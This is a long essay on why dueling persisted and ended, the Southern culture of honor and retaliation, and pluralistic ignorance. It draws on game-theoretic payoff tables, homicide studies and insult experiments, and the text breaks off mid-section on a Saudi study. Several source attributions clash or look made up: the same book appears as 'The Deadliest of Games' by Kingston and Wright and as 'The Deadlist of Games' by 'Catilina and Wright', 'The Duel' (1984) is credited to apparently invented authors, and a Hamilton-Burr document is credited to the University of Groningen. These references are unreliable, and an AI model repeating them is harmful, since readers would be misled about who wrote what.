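*The Deadliest of Games* (Kingston and Wright, 2010) describes the usual steps of a duel. One gentleman insulted another, typically by calling him a liar or by tugging his nose, which meant the same thing. The insulted man asked a friend, known as his second, to seek a retraction or an explanation. If that failed, the insulted man could send a challenge. The man he challenged had to fight, back down or refuse. If he agreed to fight, he chose the weapons, time and place, and the seconds settled the distance and the number of shots. According to Ellett's *The Death of Dueling*, the two men were almost always of similar social class.

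The seconds could often prevent bloodshed. A man who proposed a compromise himself might look afraid, but his second could propose one for him. A duel could also end the quarrel without anyone being hurt. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) quotes an 1845 newspaper report about two rival candidates for Congress who fired at each other twice from ten paces and missed. Their friends then intervened, and the two men "exchanged friendly salutations".

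If a man refused to fight, his challenger could "post" him, or publicly declare him a coward. Lenders might stop trusting him, and his friends might drop him. *Harper's Weekly* wrote in 1859 that in many American states a politician who would not fight could not win votes.

### Hamilton's reasons for fighting

In 1804 Vice President Aaron Burr challenged former Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton to a duel. A published letter had claimed that Hamilton held a "despicable" opinion of Burr. Hamilton replied that he could not avow or disavow an unspecified remark, and he quibbled over what "despicable" meant. The seconds negotiated for ten days. Burr then demanded an apology for every insult of the past fifteen years, which Library of America (2024) describes as a common way to force an opponent to fight.

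Hamilton had strong reasons to refuse Burr's challenge. George Eacker had mortally wounded Hamilton's son Philip in a duel in 1801, as Library of America recounts. In a statement found among his papers after his death, Hamilton wrote that he expected to risk much and gain nothing. He opposed dueling on religious and moral grounds, his wife and children needed him, and he worried that his creditors would lose money if his death forced a sale of his property.

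Hamilton fought anyway, partly because he had attacked Burr harshly and believed much of what he had said. He also thought his power to do good in future political crises would probably depend on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular". In letters to his wife, which the Library of Congress (2016) holds, he explained that his religious convictions required him to spare Burr's life. According to the seconds' account in the University of Groningen's *Joint statement on the Duel*, they measured ten paces, drew lots for position and loaded the pistols in each other's presence. Burr shot Hamilton, who died the next day.

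Hamilton knew that people would read his statement if he died, so he had a motive to exaggerate his reluctance. But he evidently expected them to accept public opinion as an excuse. He reasoned much like the woman in Bicchieri's example who wears a veil she dislikes because others think she ought to.

### The refusal game

*The Deadlist of Games*, an earlier model by Catilina and Wright, makes each man's best choice depend on what he loses by fighting, what he loses through shame, and the value of courage. An example with invented numbers shows how these can trap a group. Suppose a duelist has a 1 in 14 chance of dying, and his death counts as a loss of 140 points. He then loses 10 points on average by fighting. He loses 30 by refusing if everyone he deals with shuns him, and proportionally less if only some do. A man who thinks dueling immoral loses another 10 by fighting. To keep the example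 simple, nobody gains anything by showing courage.

| Share who shun a man for refusing | Cost of refusing | Cost of fighting | Cost of fighting for a moral objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If everyone shuns men who refuse to duel, even a moral objector does better by fighting. This remains true if every gentleman is an objector, as long as each expects the others to shun him for refusing. They may shun him because keeping company with a coward is itself disgraceful. If the share of people who shun refusers falls below two-thirds, objectors start to refuse, and if it falls below one-third, everyone refuses.

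In this example, dueling is inefficient because every man would be better off if no one shunned anyone for refusing. The economists who defend dueling disagree because they think the threat of a duel, or a man's willingness to fight one, gave the group a benefit that the table leaves out.

### How many duelists died

Their arguments depend partly on how dangerous duels were, and nobody knows this with any precision. Duels were illegal and often secret, and newspapers were more likely to report the ones in which someone died. Ahn and colleagues collected most of these estimates:

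| Group | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|
| American duelists, according to a writer in 1836 | 7% of duelists |
| U.S. senators who came under fire | 7% (3 of 41) |
| Eighteenth-century Irish duelists with pistols | 6% of duelists |
| Eighteenth-century Irish duelists with swords | 39% of duelists |
| U.S. naval officers | 20% of duelists |
| German duels with pistols, 1871–1918 | About 20% |
| Affairs in two American newspapers, 1860–65 | Someone died in 27% |
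| Kingston and Wright's guess | About 50% of duelists |

Ahn and colleagues describe the newspaper rate as more than three times the 1836 estimate, but they compare the newspapers' deaths per duel with the estimate's deaths per duelist. If one man died in each fatal duel, the newspaper rate is about 13.5% of duelists, or roughly twice the estimate. The Irish figures are also indirect, because they come from combining two periods in which duelists used swords and pistols in different proportions and assuming that neither weapon became more or less deadly over time.

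For American pistol duels, a risk of death between 5 and 20% for each man seems more plausible than 50%. The lower risk also makes the decision to fight easier to understand. In the refusal game, a man with a 50% chance of death would lose 70 points by fighting and only 30 by refusing, so no one would accept a challenge.

### Protecting reputations when courts could not

In *The Duel* (1984), Warren Schwartz, Keith Baxter and David Ryan asked whether Southern gentlemen who dueled could be acting efficiently. They argued that duels enforced standards of conduct that courts enforced badly. A court could make a slanderer pay damages, but money did not restore a reputation. Schwartz and his co-authors also suggested that courts were reluctant to accept the truth of an accusation as a defense, so a man who won his case had not shown that the accusation was false.

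If they are right, we would expect duels among men whose standing depended on one another's opinion, fought with weapons no more dangerous than deterrence required. Ahn and colleagues examined the duels listed in the 1984 article and could infer the cause of 23, of which 15 arose from public conflicts, such as political disputes. This suggests that public standing was often at stake, though the sample wasn't random.

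Ahn and colleagues turned a similar argument into a formal model. Two rivals compete for public esteem, and each decides how much to libel the other. Let θ be a man's true standing, *l* the amount of libel against him and γ the power of libel to mislead the public. The public sees his standing as

θ − θγ*l*/(1 + *l*).

With θ = 10, γ = 0.8 and *l* = 1, a man's apparent standing drops from 10 to 6. A duel removes a share α of the damage, so if α is 0.75, it restores him to 9. It also removes the same share of the damage he has done to his rival, so it mainly helps the man whom libel has hurt more.

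A rival who foresees a challenge may limit his libel just enough to avoid one. This works only if duels are somewhat dangerous. A harmless duel would not deter him, and if duels were nearly always fatal, he would know that the man he libeled wouldn't send a challenge. In the researchers' numerical example, libel first falls and then increases as the risk of death rises from zero. They argue that this explains why gentlemen used smooth-bore flintlock pistols, which often missed or misfired, long after better guns were available.

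The model takes the code of honor as given, assuming that the public forgets much of a libel after a duel and that refusing a challenge is usually ruinous. So it can show only that dueling might have been useful in a society that already believed in it, not that the society needed the belief. The researchers also didn't measure whether libel was rarer in the South than in the North. Their evidence on this point is mostly testimony from men who defended dueling, such as Charles Gibson, who thought public manners had worsened without it.

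### A test of social ties

*The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) explains dueling among European aristocrats as a screen, a test that separates people by what they are willing to do. From about 1500 to 1900, rulers and ministers filled many offices through patronage. They wanted to appoint men with social capital, the ties and reputation that would make them reluctant to betray a patron, but they couldn't easily see how much of it a man had. A man who had spent years building social capital had more to lose by leaving aristocratic society, so he was more willing to risk a duel to stay in it.

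Suppose that staying is worth 20 to a man who has built up social capital and 6 to one who hasn't, and that death is again a loss of 140. If the risk of death is 1 in 14 (about 7%), the expected loss from a duel is 10, so the first man fights and the second declines. At a 2% risk the expected loss is 2.8 and both fight, while at 20% it is 28 and neither does. Dueling therefore distinguishes the two men only if the risk is between about 4% and 14%.

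A screen should also depend more on chance than skill, because otherwise it would select good shots. Screening men outside the patronage system would serve no purpose, which would explain why some people weren't allowed to duel. The original quarrel could be trivial, since any insult would serve as a test. Allen and Reed say their account explains dueling's strict codes, trivial causes, restricted participation and falling lethality.

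Ahn and colleagues found no duel in their American data that led to a patronage appointment. They identified 56 senators who took part in at least one affair of honor, about 20% of all senators from states that tolerated dueling. Many men therefore seem to have reached high office without fighting. This evidence against Allen and Reed is weaker than it looks, because a man could pass the test they describe by being known to be willing to duel, and because Southern voters electing politicians differed from European ministers making appointments. Better evidence would show whether European men who refused challenges later lost appointments they would otherwise have received.

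Swords in Irish duels were about seven times as deadly as pistols, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed screen. If the screen worked with both weapons, the value of staying in aristocratic society must have fallen enormously when gentlemen switched from swords to pistols.

### Honor as credit

Kingston and Wright argue that a man's honor was largely his credit rating. Southern planters borrowed from people who knew them personally or by reputation, and these lenders could demand repayment of much of the debt at any time. A planter might own land and enslaved people worth $100,000 and owe $80,000. If an accusation of lying made all his creditors demand payment at once, and a hurried sale raised only 70% of his property's value, he would be $10,000 short and bankrupt. Kickler's *Dueling* cites a historian's similar view that honor in the South was "personal credit" with "clear economic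 value".

Kingston and Wright model dueling as a repeated game in which people meet at random. A man defends his honor at some risk to himself because future partners may take this as a sign that he deals in good faith. The model implies that dueling should be common where lenders rely on personal reputation and decline where they can check financial records. An accusation should matter most when it comes from an equal, who can claim to know the man's character. The duel can involve any weapon, as long as it is dangerous enough to make defending one's honor a real sacrifice but safe enough to be worth the risk.

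Dueling was common in places that broadly fit this account. Kingston and Wright list early modern Europe, the antebellum South, late nineteenth-century Mexico and rural Paraguay. But these places also tended to have weak courts and powerful local elites, so the pattern doesn't show that credit was the cause.

Ahn and colleagues take Kingston and Wright to imply that duels usually followed unpaid debts. They object that, of the duels reported in newspapers whose cause is known, only about 6% were over money, while just over a third were over politics. However, a planter whose rival called him a liar during an election would still have had to reassure his creditors. A better test would be whether heavily indebted men were quicker to send challenges, or whether lenders cut off men who refused a challenge.

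Kingston and Wright also claim that creditors did well whether or not the debtor survived, because his executor would sell the estate slowly and fairly. Hamilton, who was deeply in debt, feared the opposite. This is only one man's opinion, but it suggests that creditors may not always have wanted their debtors to fight.

All these theories predict a moderate level of danger, so the use of inaccurate pistols doesn't help us choose between them. It also doesn't show that dueling was useful, since two men who feel forced to fight will both prefer a weapon that probably won't kill them, as long as it is dangerous enough to prove their courage.

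### What the defenses leave out

Duels killed scores of prominent Southerners, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, and perhaps ten thousand French gentlemen between 1591 and 1610. Dueling's defenders accept these deaths in exchange for better behavior, but duels punished true accusations as readily as false ones. Newspaper editors were often challenged, and an editor who had correctly accused a politician of fraud still had to fight him or look like a coward. Ahn and colleagues model what a man says against his rival as a distortion of the truth, so their model omits the accurate reports that dueling suppressed.

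Benjamin Franklin, quoted in American Heritage, thought duels had been excusable when people believed that God would give victory to the man in the right. He complained that by his own time they settled nothing. If one man called another a liar and they fought, the result didn't show which of them had told the truth.

Dueling also didn't benefit most people. Women, the poor and enslaved people couldn't restore their reputations by challenging a gentleman, and if the code made gentlemen more polite, it did so mainly toward each other.

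Dueling was a dangerous way to show trustworthiness, and there were safer ones. A borrower can show a lender his accounts or put up property that he will lose if he cheats, and a candidate for office can get references. Allen and Reed could reply that putting up property tests a man's wealth, whereas a duel endangers rich and poor alike. Kingston and Wright could reply that Southern lenders had few reliable records to check. These are good replies to the claim that any individual duelist was foolish, but they are weaker as a defense of the custom, because Northerners faced some of the same problems and largely gave up dueling after 1804.

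The strongest argument for dueling is that it may have replaced worse violence. In 1878, Barnwell Rhett claimed that street fights were fifty times as deadly. Humanities' *Honorable Hotbloods* (2008) describes two Kentucky officers who met by chance in a hotel in 1900 and opened fire. One of them and four bystanders were killed. A duel with seconds and a ten-pace rule would have protected the bystanders. But Rhett's figure is a partisan's estimate, and the dueling code may have encouraged some street fights even as it replaced others, because it taught men to answer insults with gunfire.

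### Why bans failed

Most American states banned dueling, and European governments had tried to suppress it for centuries. According to Meade, church and state were already trying to curtail it when duelists drew up their codes. But the people who applied the laws often shared the duelists' view of honor. Jurors accepted claims of self-defense, and the surviving witnesses, usually one duelist and the two seconds, might swear that the shooting was an accident. Ahn and colleagues found a record of only one American execution for a duel. In that case, the seconds had planned a mock duel with unloaded pistols, and one man secretly loaded his.

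British military law forbade duels, but an officer who ignored an insult could lose the respect of his regiment and even his career. Many of the superiors who were supposed to punish dueling would have despised an officer who refused to fight.

In the refusal game, a criminal penalty of 100 points adds only 1 point to the expected loss from fighting if one duelist in a hundred is convicted. A moral objector still loses less by fighting (21) than by refusing (30). A harsher sentence might not help, because jurors would be even less willing to convict.

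Several states tried barring duelists from public office instead. Kentucky officeholders still swear that they have not fought a duel, sent or accepted a challenge, or acted as a second. Suppose that losing office accounts for 12 of the 30 points a man loses by refusing. If the law now takes office away from men who fight instead, a man who refuses loses 18 points, while an ordinary gentleman who fights loses 22 and an objector who fights loses 32. Both do better by refusing, even if everyone still shuns them socially. The oath also doesn't depend on a jury, because a duelist who wants office has to lie under oath, and gentlemen fought duels to deny that they were liars.

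In *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that laws barring duelists from public office changed what it meant to refuse a duel. A man who refused because dueling was a crime seemed to be hiding behind the law, but if he refused so that he could serve the public, he had an honorable excuse and onlookers couldn't be sure that he was afraid. Harwell Wells's *The End of the Affair?* (2001), a history of anti-dueling laws in antebellum America, also examines this kind of law.

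It is hard to tell how well the oaths worked. In the records Ahn and colleagues collected, at least five duels in every decade from 1800 to 1860 involved a past, current or future senator, so the oaths did not end dueling among politicians. But state oaths applied to state offices, which makes senators a poor test. The records also don't show how many men used the oaths as an excuse to avoid a fight. The excuse could help only men who wanted office, and voters who admired duelists would pressure legislators to make exceptions.

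### How dueling ended

Dueling had almost disappeared from Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen and Reed's theory links its decline to that of patronage, since a minister who appoints people on merit doesn't need to test their social ties. The timing fits only roughly, because the last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1845 and the civil service didn't generally adopt open competitive examinations until 1870. Patronage may already have been weakening when dueling declined.

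In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues instead that people gave up dueling because it had begun to bring dishonor. He gives a similar explanation for the end of footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade, and calls all three moral revolutions, meaning rapid changes in how people behave, not just in what they believe. In each case, people had known the main arguments against the practice long before they gave it up. Christians had condemned dueling for centuries, and gentlemen who agreed with them went on fighting.

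One of his examples is the duel that the Duke of Wellington fought as prime minister in 1829 against the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of plotting to bring Catholicism into government. Neither man was hurt. By then a growing popular press could make duelists look ridiculous to a wide public. Men in trade had also begun to fight duels, so dueling no longer marked anyone out as an aristocrat. Gentlemen still cared about honor, but honor increasingly required self-control. In the refusal game, this means people who once shunned a man for refusing begin to shun him for fighting.

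Appiah's account explains why moral arguments could fail for so long and then seem to succeed quickly. But it relies on a change in what people honor, which is close to what needs explaining. The press and the spread of dueling to other classes may have caused that change, but it is hard to show that ridicule preceded the decline of dueling rather than followed from it. The British government also helped end dueling. After an officer died in a duel with his brother-in-law in 1843, it amended the Articles of War to state that honorable men could apologize for an insult and accept an apology. That gave officers an excuse to refuse duels, much like the one Lessig describes, though fewer of them were dueling by then.

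In America, opinion split by region. Killing Hamilton ruined Burr politically in the North, where it prompted a campaign against dueling, but people in Nashville welcomed him as a minor hero. Ahn and colleagues found sarcasm or strong condemnation in 8 of 80 articles about duels in *The New York Times* in the 1860s, and in none of 50 in the Richmond *Daily Dispatch*. This fits Appiah's emphasis on ridicule, but mocking dueling was safe by then because Northerners had mostly stopped doing it decades earlier.

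Southern dueling ended much more abruptly. Ahn and colleagues found no senators' duels in the 1860s. They credit the growth of courts and government after the Civil War, and cite Jensen and Ramey's finding that areas with more post offices, a rough measure of the state's reach, had fewer duels. But they also cite a federal investigation that counted 2,141 murders of Black people in Louisiana in the ten years to 1875. Courts that couldn't stop those killings probably didn't give gentlemen a reliable remedy for insults. The explanation also fits Britain poorly, because gentlemen there kept dueling long after they had working courts.

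The war may have mattered more for what it did to the people who enforced the code. It killed about 13% of white Confederate males aged 10 to 44, and emancipation destroyed much of the planters' wealth. Military governments took over political offices that men had once risked losing by refusing a challenge. In the refusal game, these changes reduce the number of people whose contempt matters and the damage it can do, so the custom could collapse even if the survivors' beliefs about honor stayed the same. No one has tested this directly, but it would explain why the formal duel vanished while Southerners kept killing each other over insults.

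## Cultures of honor and retaliation

After the formal duel disappeared, white men in the American South continued to kill one another over insults. *A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014) reports that between 1980 and 2007, white people in the Deep South committed homicide at 2.8 times the rate of white people in the North. One explanation is that the South has a culture of honor, with norms that require people to answer insult or theft with force. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) give the example of Texas, where people take pride in standing up to anyone who taunts or threatens them.

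In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders from the fringes of Britain brought these norms to the South, where the norms protected people's property. If so, southerners have kept once useful norms long after most of them stopped owning herds and could call a sheriff for help.

### How retaliation protects property

A herd, unlike a field, can be stolen in one night. In the University of Michigan's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett explains that herders therefore quarrel in public to show that they won't tolerate mistreatment. On the southern frontier, law officers were often corrupt or too far away to help, so deterring thieves fell mainly to the owners.

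To keep such a reputation, a man has to defend it over small things, because onlookers who see him let an insult pass may conclude that he would let a theft pass too. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) quotes a Dallas detective who had worked on killings that began with an argument over a ten-cent jukebox record. In a culture of honor, the men in such an argument have far more than ten cents at stake, because backing down would damage their reputations.

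Suppose, with invented numbers, that two men a year would rob a herder if they expected him to back down, and that each theft would lose him 10 points. The sheriff prevents one theft in ten. A herder known for backing down therefore loses 18 points a year. One known for retaliating loses no animals but loses 12 points through fights and injuries, so he is better off. With only one potential thief, backing down would lose the herder 9 points and would be the better choice. With three it would lose him 27, so a reputation for retaliating is more valuable when there are more potential thieves.

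Now suppose policing improves until it prevents eight thefts in ten. Backing down then loses a herder only 4 points, so he should stop retaliating. But after generations of fighting, his neighbors may despise any man who backs down. Suppose he loses another 16 points if all of them despise him, and proportionally less if only some do.

| Thefts prevented | Neighbors who despise a man for backing down | Loss from backing down | Loss from retaliating |
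|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 18 | 12 |
| 80% | None | 4 | 12 |
| 80% | 25% | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 100% | 20 | 12 |

If men who retaliate also despise those who don't, there are two stable outcomes when policing is good. Either everyone retaliates and each man loses 12, or no one does and each loses 4. The norm of retaliation protected people when policing was weak. It is now inefficient, but it persists because a man who abandons it alone loses 20 rather than 12.

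Courts could still end the norm by punishing men who retaliate. In the example, they would have to add more than 8 points to the expected loss from fighting. Southern courts often added very little. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1934 account claiming that in much of the South, no jury would convict a killer whose victim had insulted him and ignored a warning to take the insult back.

### Simulated honor cultures

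In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak and colleagues (2016) used a computer simulation to study when such norms arise. Each simulated person, or agent, followed one of four strategies. Aggressive agents attacked those who seemed weaker. Honor agents always fought back, even against someone stronger. Others fought back only if they expected to win, and the rest called the police. Agents who lost too much strength died, and their replacements usually copied the strategy of someone the dead agent had known.

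A set of 55,000 simulations varied how reliably the police came and how much strength an agent needed to survive. Honor agents survived where the police were unreliable, even in very harsh conditions. Their numbers followed those of the aggressive agents in a cycle, much as the number of foxes follows the number of rabbits. Where the police were reliable, both honor and aggressive agents died out.

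Some of the model's rules favored honor. For example, an agent who called the police lost more reputation than one who gave up. But the researchers report that their conclusions also held in a version without reputation. A more serious limitation is that agents use reputation only to decide whether to attack and how to respond to an attack, so nobody shuns an agent for backing down. The model can therefore explain how a culture of honor takes hold in a lawless place, but it implies that the culture should disappear once laws are enforced, whereas the South's culture of honor persisted.

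A later simulation in *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a place's first settlers also matter. It includes agents who cooperate willingly and punish anyone who doesn't, even at a loss to themselves. This helps them among opportunists, who behave well only toward agents who might punish them, but it leads to feuds with other agents like themselves. Some strategies became established only if enough agents used them at the start, so two equally lawless places could end up with different norms.

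### Scots-Irish settlers and homicide

Grosjean looked for an effect of this kind in American settlement records. The Scots-Irish were Protestants from Ulster whose families had mostly come from the border between England and Scotland. People in Ulster and the border region had long settled disputes by feuding because the state barely reached them. More than 200,000 Scots-Irish moved to America between 1717 and 1775. In New England and Virginia, they made up less than 4% of the population between 1676 and 1800 but committed 18% of the homicides.

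Grosjean compared counties' shares of Scots-Irish and Scottish settlers in the 1790 census with their homicide rates in 2000–2007, using all counties with the necessary records. Her controls included income, education, inequality, racial composition and the number of enslaved people in 1790. In the Deep South, each additional percentage point in the settlers' share was associated with a 25% higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or 18% when she compared only counties in the same state. She found no such association in the North.

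German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but their numbers did not predict homicide. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers did not consistently have more robbery. The additional killings were mostly between acquaintances, as we would expect if men were defending their reputations, although this result was barely significant when Grosjean compared counties within states. Her Deep South figures come from only 39 counties, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected them.

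She then asked whether weak government explained the difference between North and South. She measured the strength of local government by the age of the county and the number of newspapers per person in 1840, reasoning that newspapers help hold officials to account. In an average county, an additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with 15% more homicide by white offenders. In a county with the weakest government, it was associated with 80% more. Weak government without Scots-Irish settlers did not predict homicide.

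Newspapers and a county's age are only indirect measures of how well its courts worked, and Grosjean warns that an unmeasured factor could have affected both government and violence. But her results fit the idea that a culture of honor needs both weak law and enough people who already practice it.

The Scots-Irish made up no more than 10% of the population in nine counties out of ten, which makes their influence puzzling. In an earlier version of the paper, Grosjean concluded that other white settlers had adopted their norms. The payoff example suggests why they might have. If thieves avoid fierce families and rob their neighbors instead, each family that becomes fierce leaves more thieves to rob the other families, giving them more reason to become fierce too.

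### Was herding the cause?

The evidence that herding itself made southerners violent is weaker. In a 2010 draft, Grosjean reported that the Scots-Irish effect was stronger in counties that had kept many pigs and sheep. She took this as confirmation of the herding theory, but by 2014 she no longer did. Across all the counties, livestock numbers did not predict violence, either alone or in combination with Scots-Irish settlement, though the combination did matter within the South. She also notes that earlier researchers, including Rivera, Chu and Loftin (2002), had struggled to find a robust link between homicide and any single factor such as local ecology.

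The evidence for herding is stronger in worldwide comparisons. *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and colleagues, 2021) combined ethnographic records and folklore with modern surveys and conflict data. It found that groups whose ancestors relied more on herding have more conflict today, and their members say they are more willing to take revenge. So herding may help to create cultures of honor in general, even if it doesn't explain which southern counties are violent. The planters who fought duels were not defending herds, and Nisbett himself traces part of the southern tradition to English cavaliers.

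Powerful people who have little to fear from thieves can also hold to honor norms. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a survey of how people in 22 Indian hamlets would respond if someone harmed them. When the other person's motive was unclear, high-caste respondents were much more likely than low-caste ones to say they would retaliate. One explained that "otherwise people will think I am weak".

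The same researchers had people in Uttar Pradesh play a repeated investment game, described in Ideas for India. Two players did best if both made a large investment, but a player who did so alone lost half his stake for that round. High-caste players were disproportionately likely to retaliate. A player who treats a partner's mistake as an insult and punishes him for it can leave them both stuck with small investments, so honor can keep people in a bad equilibrium even without violence.

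### An insult in a hallway

If southerners no longer need to retaliate, they may still do so because they fear other people's contempt, or because their upbringing has made it a reflex. Cohen and colleagues studied how people react to insults in three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. Each student walked down a hallway on an errand, and a member of the research team bumped into some of them and called them an "asshole".

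The first experiment had 83 students. Observers judged that 65% of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, while 85% of the insulted southerners were at least as angry as amused. The students then finished a story in which a man tries to kiss another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted wrote endings in which the fiancé attacked or threatened the man, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among northerners, the insult made no significant difference.

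In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, increased by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33 to 42% in everyone else. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4 to 6% in the other groups. In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man weighing 250 pounds walked straight toward each student down a passage too narrow for two. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away, while insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. Northerners stepped aside at 75 inches if they had not been insulted and at 59 inches if they had.

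The hormone results are weaker than they look, and weaker than the results from the story and the narrow passage. The main statistical test compared insulted southerners with the other three groups combined, so it didn't directly test whether the insult affected southerners more than northerners. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that neither hormone result would pass that test.

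The insult also had no effect on several other measures, including how students completed ambiguous words, how much electric shock they agreed to take and how they answered questions about drinking and driving fast. Cohen and colleagues argue that it mattered only when honor was at stake. This is plausible, but they offered some of their explanations after seeing the results. The southerners were well-off and had chosen to leave the South, which would tend to weaken the effect. But they were also a minority at Michigan, which may have made them touchier. Cohen (1998) cites two more sets of experiments in support of the same pattern, though he was an author of both.

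If men retaliate only to protect their reputations, an insult should matter much more in front of witnesses. In most of the tests, witnesses made no difference. The researchers suggest that this was because the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never see again. But that also means the students had no reputation to protect, and the southerners still reacted. Their reaction looks like a habit they brought from home.

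One result suggests the opposite. Some students later met a person who had watched the insult, and had to guess what he thought of them. Southerners insulted in front of him expected him to see them as less tough and manly. Their guesses averaged 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 for southerners who had been insulted without witnesses or not at all. Northerners' guesses barely changed. The southerners thought they had lost the witness's respect, but the insult did not change how manly they considered themselves.

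### How others treat men who fight and men who don't

Southern men had some reason to expect this loss of respect. In national surveys that Cohen and colleagues summarize, white southern men were more likely than northerners to approve of hitting a drunk who bumps into a man and his wife on the street, and to call someone "not much of a man" if he failed to fight a person who had insulted him. They were no more likely to approve of violence in general.

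The penalty for fighting may also be lower in the South. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* (1997), Nisbett and Cohen wrote to employers across the United States, posing as job applicants who had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies were more likely than northern ones to send understanding and cooperative replies. The researchers also sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing provoked by an insult to the attacker's family. Southern papers tended to treat the attacker more sympathetically.

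The first experiment doesn't show that these companies would have hired a killer, because an employer can send a kind letter without offering a job. But a man can decide to fight without expecting a job offer, as long as he believes people will understand why he did it. In the payoff example, this sympathy keeps the loss from retaliating close to 12 even when fighting is a crime.

Southern men may misjudge one another's views on aggression. Vandello, Cohen and Ransom (2008), in *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences in Perceptions of Norms About Aggression*, compared men's reports of their own aggressiveness with their estimates of their peers'. Southern men overestimated their peers' aggressiveness more than northern men did. Some of the gap between reports and estimates may arise because people play down their own aggression to researchers. But northerners presumably do this too, so it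 doesn't easily explain the regional difference.

Mistakes like this could sustain retaliation when real contempt no longer would. Suppose policing is good and only 25% of a man's neighbors would despise him for backing down, but he believes 75% would. He would lose 8 points by backing down, but he expects to lose 16, so he fights and loses 12. His neighbors then take the fight as evidence that he believes in fighting. This would be a form of pluralistic ignorance if most of them privately rejected the norm, but the survey answers suggest that men can also overestimate one another's support for a norm that many do support.

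### Sanctions, upbringing and the law

Grosjean's comparisons count against two simpler explanations. If weak government alone caused the violence, southern counties with few Scots-Irish settlers should have been violent too. If the Scots-Irish passed a violent temperament to their descendants, the counties they settled in New England should still have more homicide, since the settlers there were once as violent as those in Virginia. Grosjean proposes that parents taught their children to retaliate in places where retaliation was useful, but not elsewhere.

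The equilibrium account adds that retaliation can continue after it stops protecting property, because a man who backs down still loses his neighbors' respect. The surveys and the employers' letters show that southerners treat men who fight differently from men who don't, but not that this treatment makes men fight. Upbringing better explains why the students in Michigan reacted strongly among strangers who would never shun them.

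The pace of change also gives some support to upbringing as an explanation. Grosjean estimates that the link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide weakened by about 3.4% a year between 1980 and 2007, a rate that would halve it every twenty years. Americans of Scots-Irish ancestry in the Deep South were more likely than others to own a gun and to distrust the federal government, and these differences were much larger among those born before 1953. A norm that rested only on mutual contempt should hold steady and then collapse. But a gradual decline could also come from many towns reaching their tipping points in different years, and regional statistics can't separate the two explanations.

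An experiment could test whether southern men fight over insults because of what they expect of one another or because of what their parents taught them. Researchers could tell men in some southern towns how few of their neighbors would despise them for walking away, much as the organizers in Somalia announced the result of their secret vote on female genital cutting. If those men then let more insults pass than men in southern towns where researchers hadn't done this, their expectations of one another had been keeping them fighting. If nothing changed, the cause would more likely be what their parents had taught them.

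## Norms that most people privately reject

Southern men overestimate how aggressive other southern men are, and some people in the Somali trial underestimated how many of their neighbors opposed infibulation. If such mistakes are large enough, a norm can survive after most people have turned against it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others support it.

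A bad norm can persist even when people know that others also want to abandon it. In the marriage-matching game, a family that stopped cutting its daughters on its own would hurt their marriage prospects, even if it knew that every other family wanted to stop. Under pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, people fear disapproval from neighbors who actually agree with them, and accurate information could remove that fear.

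### How people misread one another

People can see whether their neighbors follow a norm, but they usually have to guess why. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for hiding one's real preferences and expressing more acceptable ones. A man who hides his doubts protects himself, but he also gives his neighbors another reason to think the norm is popular. They then hide their own doubts, and he takes their silence as support.

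Kuran applied this idea to the Soviet bloc, where many people opposed communist rule but took their neighbors' displays of loyalty as genuine. The idea also helps explain why such regimes can fall suddenly. Suppose that ten people all privately oppose a norm. One will say so even if nobody else has, another will speak once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to nine. The first person speaks, and the rest follow in turn until all ten are openly opposed. But if the person who was waiting for one other is slightly more cautious and waits for two, nobody follows the first speaker. The two groups have almost the same opinions and looked identical before anyone spoke, so an observer could not have predicted which norm would collapse.

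Researchers have found pluralistic ignorance in very different groups. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites a 1932 study of a religious community whose members publicly condemned gambling, smoking and drinking but did all three in private. It also cites O'Gorman's finding that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly exaggerated other whites' support for segregation. Kitts found that students in five vegetarian housing cooperatives overestimated support for dietary rules that many of them broke in private. This seemed to result more from how much each student saw of what the others ate than from faulty reasoning.

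How long people misjudge each other's views may depend on how strictly their society enforces its norms. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) built a mathematical model comparing "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, with more flexible "loose" ones. They use it to explain why people often underestimate support for women's rights or action on climate change, and why opinion and behavior realign faster in some societies. Based on the model, they suggest sharing accurate information as one remedy in loose cultures.

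### What Saudi men thought other men believed

The best-known test of that remedy took place in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Few Saudi women worked outside the home, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from across Riyadh. Each session had about thirty men from the same neighborhood, and on average each man knew fifteen of the others.

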